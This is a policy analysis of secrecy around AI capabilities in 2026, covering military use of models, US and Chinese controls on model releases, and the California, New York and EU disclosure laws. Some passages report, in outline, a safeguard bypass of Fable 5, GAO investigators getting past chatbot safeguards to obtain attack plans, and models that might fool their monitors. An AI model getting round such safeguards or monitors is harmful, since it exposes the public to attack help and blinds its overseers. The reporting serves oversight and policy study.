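| Unit 8200's language model | A former officer in 2024, then journalists in March 2025 | Journalists, in outline | Not confirmed |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic, June 2025, after agencies had begun using it | Anthropic, in outline | Not disclosed by the agencies |

Project Maven began as an effort to find objects such as vehicles in drone video, which human analysts could not watch fast enough. The Pentagon discussed the project openly in the summer of 2017 but said less about its suppliers, and the public learned of Google's part only in March 2018, from the website Gizmodo. Thousands of Google employees protested, and the company let the contract lapse, but the project continued with other companies. In February 2024, almost seven years after Maven began, an official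 at US Central Command told Bloomberg that its software had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February.

The Pentagon announced the programme early and confirmed that particular use within weeks. Outsiders still lack a measure of how well the system works, such as how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. An enemy could use that error rate to hide from the system, and the public would need it to judge whether the system is safe to use.

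Israel's Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, built its own language model from intercepted Arabic phone calls and messages. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed the project in March 2025. They reported that the unit had collected about 100 billion words to build a system that could answer questions about the people it was watching. The unit had stepped up the work after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, so the project stayed out of the news for up to 17 months. One of its builders, who had left the army, described it at a public conference in 2024, but hardly anyone noticed. The army did not answer the journalists' questions about the model, and they could not establish whether it was in use.

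Suppliers of commercial models have been much quicker. Microsoft told Bloomberg in May 2024 that, after 18 months of work, it had put GPT-4 on a network for American intelligence agencies that was cut off from the internet. About 10,000 people could in theory use it. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 and said that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using it. It said the models refuse less often when given classified material and understand more languages important to intelligence work. It did not publish test scores or say when the agencies had started using the models.

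Neither company disclosed what its customers did with the models. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Anthropic would not say whether they had.

Both companies had adapted models already on sale, so outsiders could estimate the secret version's abilities from the public one. That supports the view that governments will act as customers and keep only their own applications secret. Such estimates become unreliable if a supplier trains a model on secret material. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies could do this. A model trained on decades of intercepts might have abilities that no public version has, and neither the supplier's system card nor its customers would reveal them.

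### Why nobody publishes the tests

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that states and suppliers both have weak incentives to disclose how AI performs in diplomacy and security. A foreign ministry doesn't want its counterparts to know which tasks it gives to a model or where the model goes wrong, since they could exploit this. A supplier has contracts to honour and a reputation to protect. The public often pushes companies to disclose, but here the two parties that know most about the AI's performance both prefer not to.

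Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of research on AI and related fields from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, to see how much the public knows. They found twelve papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Five used real-world tasks, and seven used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy.

The exact figure of twelve is uncertain. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 of the records their search had rejected and found no relevant papers. Even if those 500 were a random sample, this result cannot rule out that up to about 0.6 per cent of the rejected records, or some 470 papers, are relevant. The search also covers only published research, which may be scarce because diplomacy is hard to score. Pozniak and Sania concede that governments and suppliers may have classified evaluations of their own.

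Pozniak and Sania are more convincing when they warn that secrecy can also leave the government uninformed. An agency that buys a model may have little access to its inner workings or to the supplier's record of failures. They suggest redacted system cards and secure sites where approved outsiders could test the systems. Either would let a government disclose that a model is unreliable at, say, judging whether a rival is preparing for war, without revealing which crisis it had in mind.

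### The double black box

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar and former White House national security lawyer Ashley Deeks examines how the use of AI in national security affects democratic control. The first black box is national security work, which officials classify and the public cannot watch. The second is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may be unable to follow. Each makes the other worse, because officials who cannot explain why a model picked out a target cannot fully account for the decision to an oversight committee, and secrecy keeps away outside experts who might have found the model's faults. Deeks fears that agencies will find it harder to show that they have acted lawfully and competently, and that others will find it harder to hold them responsible when they have not.

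Defenders of the present system reply that a spy agency can be accountable without revealing its capabilities to its enemies, because keeping them secret from the public does not mean keeping them secret from everyone. Members of the congressional intelligence committees receive classified briefings, and inspectors general can demand an agency's records. The Pentagon's inspector general, for example, examined how officials managed the Maven contracts and published findings in 2022.

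Effective oversight of a state's AI programme depends on whether the overseers can understand what they see. An inspector can establish from documents whether officials followed the procurement rules, but testing whether a model is reliable takes specialists, computing power and access to the model, and few committees have any of these. Overseers must also know that there is something to ask about. Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing it existed.

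Deeks proposes, among other remedies, a law modelled on the one for covert action. It would require the president to approve the riskiest uses of AI and notify Congress. Legislators would then learn of a capability much sooner, but they would have to keep it secret, so the public might wait as long as before.

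## How governments have controlled test results and releases

In 2026 governments also had to decide how to handle powerful models built by private companies. They had three kinds of control, which news reports often confused. Delaying a release makes everyone outside the developer wait for the model. Restricting foreign access lets people at home use the model but not people abroad. Hiding a finding keeps the public from learning what the testers discovered. A government could, for example, delay a model's release for a month and still publish its test scores on the first day of the delay.

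| Date in 2026 | Event | Delayed a release? | Restricted foreign access? | Hid a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US order sets up voluntary testing before release | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No | Lets officials keep results secret |
| Early June | White House halts CAISI's public reports | No | No | Yes |
| 12 June | US directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, Anthropic had already released them | Yes, and every other user lost access too | In part |
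| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Yes | Unclear | None known |
| August | US completes a confidential testing framework | As in June | No | Hides the rules |
| September | US reportedly asks to test new models before Britain does | No | Yes, for foreign testers | Indirectly |
| 16 October | China proposes export limits on AI technology | No | Yes, if adopted | No |

### The order of 2 June

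President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He had refused to sign an earlier draft in May because he did not want the government to slow innovation. That draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a new model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, while the signed order allows 30.

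*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are powerful enough to matter. The agency bases this decision on classified tests of cyber ability. A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

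The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to partners, which may be much earlier than its public release, although news reports often described them as coming before public release. Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview on 7 April and released a comparable model to everyone on 9 June. Under the order, officials could have started testing on 8 March, 93 days before the comparable model's public release.

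The order does not require a licence for new models. Officials may share their assessments with developers but have no duty to publish them, and nondisclosure terms can cover the government's access. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

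The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which agencies and companies look for software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. As with the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials could report each flaw without revealing that the model can find it.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish assessments of what models could do and how they compared. The week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told the unit to stop publishing the assessments while they put the order into effect. The Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were working together on the president's AI agenda and praised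 Cairncross.

Some officials saw the halt as part of a struggle over who tests models. They complained that the order gave security agencies work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's powers. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, worried more that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the industry.

This is the clearest case of a government hiding findings, because CAISI kept testing models and had been free to publish the results. Outsiders do not know whether the unpublished assessments describe a frontier capability.

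Officials gave a temporary reason for the halt in publishing. They had finished the testing framework by the beginning of August, but CAISI was still not publishing on 8 November, when the Associated Press reported on it in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). If the halt was meant to last only until the new system was ready, it had lasted three months too long. Disorganisation may explain some of the delay. The White House had removed CAISI's director in April after four days in the job, his successor resigned within months, and the unit still had no permanent head.

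### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

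The government's letter did not detail its security concern. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. It had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a bypass. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a broader US concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse such models.

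Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cyber security industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. The television station WPXI carried his remarks in an Associated Press report on 26 June.

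The government might have settled the argument by publishing its test results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. The results apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Outsiders still can't tell whether the tests supported the directive.

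The government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. By 8 July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5, after Anthropic added safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still available only to some organisations in the United States.

The directive formally restricted only foreign access, but in practice it withdrew the product from all users. It did little to hide the government's concern, because Anthropic published its account of the technique the same day. A government that acts against a product already on the market will struggle to keep its reasons secret if the company can explain them to customers. Secrecy would be easier with an unreleased model, particularly if the company also wanted to keep quiet.

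### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners that the administration had approved. The company had shown officials its release plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. It also gave officials the partners' details, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral, but did not name the partners publicly.

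OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The company accepted the limits as a short-term step but said they should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to thorough safety testing but wrote that he did not like "the government picking the customers". The administration approved the model for wider release in July.

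The government delayed this release but did not hide the model's existence or, as far as anyone knows, its capabilities. OpenAI warned that such a process could keep the best tools from international partners, but without the list of approved partners, nobody can tell whether it did.

Officials described cooperation as voluntary, but OpenAI faced that choice two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's newest models off the market. A company in that position may agree to a delay it would otherwise refuse.

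### The confidential testing framework

By early August the White House had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. Semafor reported on 5 August that officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not publish the details. According to Politico, the framework covers only the strongest American models and exempts cheaper ones. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part.

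Officials were therefore hiding the rules of testing, which is different from hiding a particular finding. But without the rules, the public can't tell whether a model released without government comment passed the tests, failed them or was never tested.

Confidential government testing did not stop OpenAI from disclosing what it knew about Astra. In September Altman said the company had submitted the model for review and found the process productive. By then OpenAI had already announced that Astra had reached the company's critical level for cyber attack. OpenAI was therefore the main American source of public information about Astra's abilities, though government testers may have learned as much or more.

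Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. Officials first released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The readable parts showed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in November the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

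Deana El-Mallawany, the non-profit's lead counsel, argues that when only a few powerful officials and companies know the rules, corruption is easier and avoidable mistakes are more likely. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which also asked the White House to publish the framework, says the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

### The case for a private head start

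A Semafor writer defending secrecy concedes that secret tests inspire no confidence, and that nobody would accept them for medicines or cars. But he thinks critics exaggerate what the government is hiding, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. He thinks the framework is useful mainly because it gives the government early notice of what is coming. That knowledge could help with both cyber attack and defence, and a state would want to keep it private anyway.

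The argument for secrecy is strongest for the particular flaws a model finds, since publishing them before anyone has repaired them would help attackers. Testers also have good reason to keep the exact tasks secret, so that the answers don't end up in the training data of later models. It is less clear why officials must hide the general criteria or the number of models they have tested, since publishing either would reduce the 30-day advantage only slightly.

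The NSA's espionage complicates the defence, because a head start would be more useful to the agency if fewer people knew what the model could do. The June order directs the NSA to benchmark models but does not specify how to weigh that advantage against informing the public.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog that works for Congress, has shown that an agency can publish worrying test results without giving instructions that others could follow. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring. Two tests concerned an explosive attack and two concerned an attack on the electricity grid. Investigators got round the safeguards on every platform and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. After adding information from outside sources and their own experience,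 they judged the resulting plans largely viable.

The GAO released its report on 18 November but withheld the prompts, the methods and the names of the platforms in the detailed findings. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. The comparison with the NSA is imperfect because the GAO tested publicly available products and so had no early access to protect.

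### A testing unit closer to the White House

In the autumn, CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally, according to ABC News. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

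Critics fear that political appointees could change or soften the unit's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. Both could happen. As long as CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if officials changed its findings.

A more prominent unit might also keep the president better informed without telling the public anything more. In June, according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to the unit, which suggests that more prominence could help.

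### What Britain's testers can publish

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has far more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer counts $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. The two counts imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

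UK AISI publishes some of its findings itself, and developers disclose others in their own documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

The testing of GPT-6 Astra shows why it matters that outside testers publish their own results. The institute tested the model before release, and its finding on supply-chain attacks gave outsiders reason to doubt how far OpenAI's more favourable decoy tests applied. But the institute published it only after customers had begun using the model.

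UK AISI can publish test results only for models it can access, and it has no power to demand access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had been able to use the model.

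Three weeks later, the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the National Cyber Director's office had asked the companies not to share the models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The companies did not immediately confirm this. A senior American official defended the request, saying the companies were American and the American government had done the same with every new frontier model.

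The request restricts foreign access, although it affects an ally's safety testers. As reported, it would only delay Britain's access, so Britain could still evaluate the model later. But the delay could keep the public uninformed in the weeks just before and after release, when information matters most. If American testers see a model first and publish nothing, and the British testers who would publish have not seen it, the public must rely on the developer for information about the model.

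### Beijing's talks with developers

China's government began discussing limits on its own companies' models while the American controls on Fable 5 were in force. The Straits Times reported on 8 July that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Three people familiar with the meetings said they were about overseas access to the most advanced models, including some not yet released.

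Two of the sources said the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones. One said officials had discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. None of this was settled. Two sources said officials were deeply worried about Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws and feared that Washington might use it against Chinese interests.

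In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had already gone further, proposing light registration for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on releasing the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or at least abroad. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the proposals. A ban on public release would remove the main occasion on which developers disclose what a model can do, though it would not itself forbid disclosure.

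### Announcement 48

The public result of the ministry's work was MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), published on 16 October. The announcement proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment.

Under the proposal, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of these conditions:

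- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects, such as overall performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) applies these conditions to existing models. No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The draft doesn't specify which ranking counts for the ranking condition.

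The draft is stricter about cyber attack. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that China would ban exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and require a licence for certain technology that helps find software flaws. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights abroad would therefore have a reason to weaken the model's cyber functions first. Foreign testers would learn less about the full version, even if the developer disclosed that it had removed something.

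Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or over the internet. The ministry told journalists that such services do not count as exports of the model's technology, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Installing the model on computers abroad counts as an export, although a company using its own overseas cloud could qualify for an automatic licence. China would therefore mainly control who obtains the weights and the methods, whereas the American directive of 12 June stopped foreigners from using Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic had never published.

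The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from people who might attack infrastructure, defence industries or government systems, and to ensure AI stays under human control. It describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, discusses the commercial motive more openly, citing analysts who want to stop core technologies from leaving the country. A consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) called it "more than routine maintenance", because China has a growing lead in the industries concerned.

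### Open models under the new rules

President Xi Jinping has publicly supported open-source AI, and the draft exempts technology that a developer has already put in the public domain by publishing a paper or releasing a model openly. The ministry also promises automatic licences for open-source AI, under which companies would in most cases get permission as soon as they apply. The draft does not include the ban on open releases that some had discussed earlier in the year. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek still favour publishing their models' weights.

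Even with an automatic licence, the state would learn about a model before foreigners could download it, and officials would have a chance to refuse. A weaker form of this control is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters of any listed technology have had to register with the ministry first, naming the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The requirement also covers exports that companies had begun but not completed. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes exports without a contract, which may be a way of covering open releases. If so, Chinese officials could learn about some models before the public does, as American officials do.

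The draft gives developers reasons both to disclose and to withhold. Published technology is exempt, so they have an incentive to release large models before the rules become final. Once the rules apply, a company whose model is just below the other limits might keep it out of public rankings so that it does not appear in a top ten. That would work only for smaller models, and the company would lose publicity that it probably wants.

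Alibaba says it plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, well above the proposed limit. If it keeps a flagship model's weights private, that alone will not show that the Chinese government told it to. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all had both open and closed models before the October announcement, and closed models are easier to charge for.

The October measures would let the state restrict foreign access and might delay some releases while officials consider a licence. They do not require anyone to hide a test result, so a Chinese laboratory could announce a new capability, publish its scores and then apply for permission to export the weights.

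### November and December

The proposed Chinese limits were still a draft after the consultation closed. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (17 November 2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies not to treat the planned bans and licences as law, but told them to comply with the registration rule. Akin gave the same account three days later.

Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill on 10 November that would make government testing compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information about training and safety tests, before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed the deadline. The deadline would not by itself require the NSA to publish its findings.

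*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that by 4 December the companies were meeting the White House's new Super Intelligence Force to arrange outside audits. The same month the NSA, which had helped run a confidential testing system for months, chose to warn the public that AI companies' discoveries threatened encryption.

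## Promises and laws that require disclosure

The three best-known laws on frontier AI do not require a developer to tell the public what an unreleased model can do. California and New York require confidential reports about models that a company uses only internally, and the European Union mostly does not regulate such models. Anthropic has promised to publish more than any of these laws require, but it decides when the promise applies.

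### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model". A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer can publish the same information in a system card instead. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, so releasing it to a few dozen chosen partners seems to count, but giving it to outside testers does not.

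A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal ..." of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only staff with a specific need to know may see these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law. The California Legislature's Assembly analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that late amendments removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

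A summary does not have to mention every dangerous ability. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyber attacks, the model must also be acting with "no meaningful human oversight". A model that helps a skilled hacker work ten times faster may not meet that definition if the hacker stays in charge throughout.

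Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the intrusion into Australia's Medicare files would probably not have qualified, and nor would an alarming test result.

Under the law, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it spoke reasonably and in good faith. It can decline to comment on an unreleased model, but a flat denial could cost it up to $1 million. When it publishes a required document, it may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its cyber security. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

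Employees who assess or manage serious risks can report a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and the company is not allowed to punish them for it. This protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act, whose final form is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's law, including the size thresholds and the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. As of December 2026 it is not yet in force, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has opened its registration portal, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

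The New York office that receives the reports has somewhat more power than its Californian counterpart. Under current guidance, developers' summaries are due 30 days after the end of each quarter, and a developer needs the office's agreement to follow a different schedule. The office can pass the summaries to other government bodies, and it may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's 15 days.

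New York's RAISE Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million. A similar Illinois law that also requires independent audits will take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In November one of its two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws survive. The bill has not become law, and on 2 December Keith wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that there was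 still no comprehensive federal law. The federal government's own testing framework is voluntary and confidential.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models that a company places on the European market. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. This notice concerns computing power and need not describe what the model can do.

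A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. The report must cover "how the model has been used and is expected to be used", including any use in developing or evaluating other models. Signatories publish a summary only if the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts direct reporting to regulators in Europe with public reporting in California.

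These rules mostly don't cover unreleased models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under its preamble, the duties also should not apply to a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, provided nobody's rights are affected. The duties might or might not apply to a company that uses an unreleased model to write code for the products it sells in Europe.

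European fines are much larger than the American ones. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit is $600 million.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Covers purely internal use? | Who receives information about internal use | Maximum penalty |
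|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | A state office, in confidence | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | A state office, in confidence | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Mostly not | The AI Office, once the model goes on the market | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework and be open about how they carried it out. They may withhold anything that would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but should still share those details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. The signatories include Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute,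 the Abu Dhabi government's research centre. If a government is directing a company and wants to keep a capability secret, telling that government about it will not make it public.

The commitments are also about how companies manage risk in general. A company could keep all of them without publishing a test result for a model it uses only internally.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer to requiring disclosure. Since February 2026, the company has promised to publish redacted risk reports every three to six months. But it decides which internal models are risky enough to include, so readers could question the February report's coverage of Claude Mythos Preview.

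In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could learn of a capability within days of the staff doing so. The public would benefit only if the evaluators' terms let them publish what they find, or at least say when the company is withholding something important.

Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement under which the industry would effectively police itself. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but those procedures may well allow it to disclose nothing.

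The reported charter of the government's new Super Intelligence Force also proposes studying whether AI laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times. The Force has 120 days to report to the president. If Congress passed such a law, companies would have to tell officials about attacks and failures, but they could still keep quiet about a model that had simply become more capable. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

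### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Researchers have mostly judged compliance from public documents. This method can detect a missing report, but not a capability that a company has kept entirely to itself.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that they had made to the Biden administration from 2023. Their detailed marking scheme gave credit only for behaviour supported by public evidence. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies averaged only 17 per cent on protecting model weights. Some may have protected their weights well without saying so, so the low figure reflects how much companies disclose as well as how secure their weights are.

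METR made a simpler check on the Seoul promise by collecting the safety policies that companies had published. It found twelve among the 20 signatories, some of which missed the promised deadline of February 2025. xAI, for example, published a draft that month and the final version in August.

Companies have also published individual reports late. Google gave the public an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card on 16 April, 22 days later. A group of British MPs accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" release counts as a release.

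California's law has made some promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can now be fined. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cyber risk, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence that the model could. The group could make this case because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk rating, whereas outsiders would have had only the framework for an internal model.

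Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. SB 53 permits this as long as they publish a material change and their reasons within 30 days.

### What Charnock and colleagues want companies to report

Charnock and colleagues argue that the existing rules don't specify which facts about internal models developers should disclose. They propose questions in four categories and admit that answering them carries risks.

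| Category | Example of what to disclose | Risk they concede | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models surpass public ones, for example in cyber attack | Rivals may learn the company's research strategy or speed up | Publish general summaries, and give sensitive details to regulators or under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Rivals may copy working methods, and a low share may attract criticism | Describe uses broadly in public and precisely to trusted outsiders |
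| Safety measures | Whether staff have tested if a model can fool its monitors | Attackers, or a misaligned model, may learn where the safeguards are weak | Redact the public version and share the rest through secure channels |
| Governance | Who can use the internal models | Poor practices may embarrass the company | Let outsiders review the practices in confidence |

They concede that confidentiality doesn't remove every risk, since a regulator may dislike what it reads. A duty to publish could also discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, because it might have to report the results. They think the benefit of finding weaknesses early outweighs this.

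One proposal would have a company report whenever its use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. If the company can't answer every question, it would prioritise four, including how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones. If the answers were published, anything the company considered relevant would be disclosed within about three months.

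But for now they would leave developers to decide what goes in the public report and what goes in the private one. A nervous company would presumably put its most important discovery in the private one. In response to the related worry that companies might mislead, they point out that written reports create a record that others can later hold against the companies. That argument is stronger for public reports, because many more people can compare them with what happens afterwards.

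### A new cyber capability inside a company

Suppose a large American developer, with offices in California and New York, trains a model called Osprey. On 1 December 2026, staff first see it break into a simulated power company without human help. They finish testing on 15 January 2027 and confirm the result. The company then uses Osprey only to write code and run experiments.

| Law | What officials receive | What the public receives |
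|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A risk summary, normally within three months | Nothing about Osprey |
| RAISE Act | A risk summary by 30 April 2027, on the current guidance | Nothing about Osprey |
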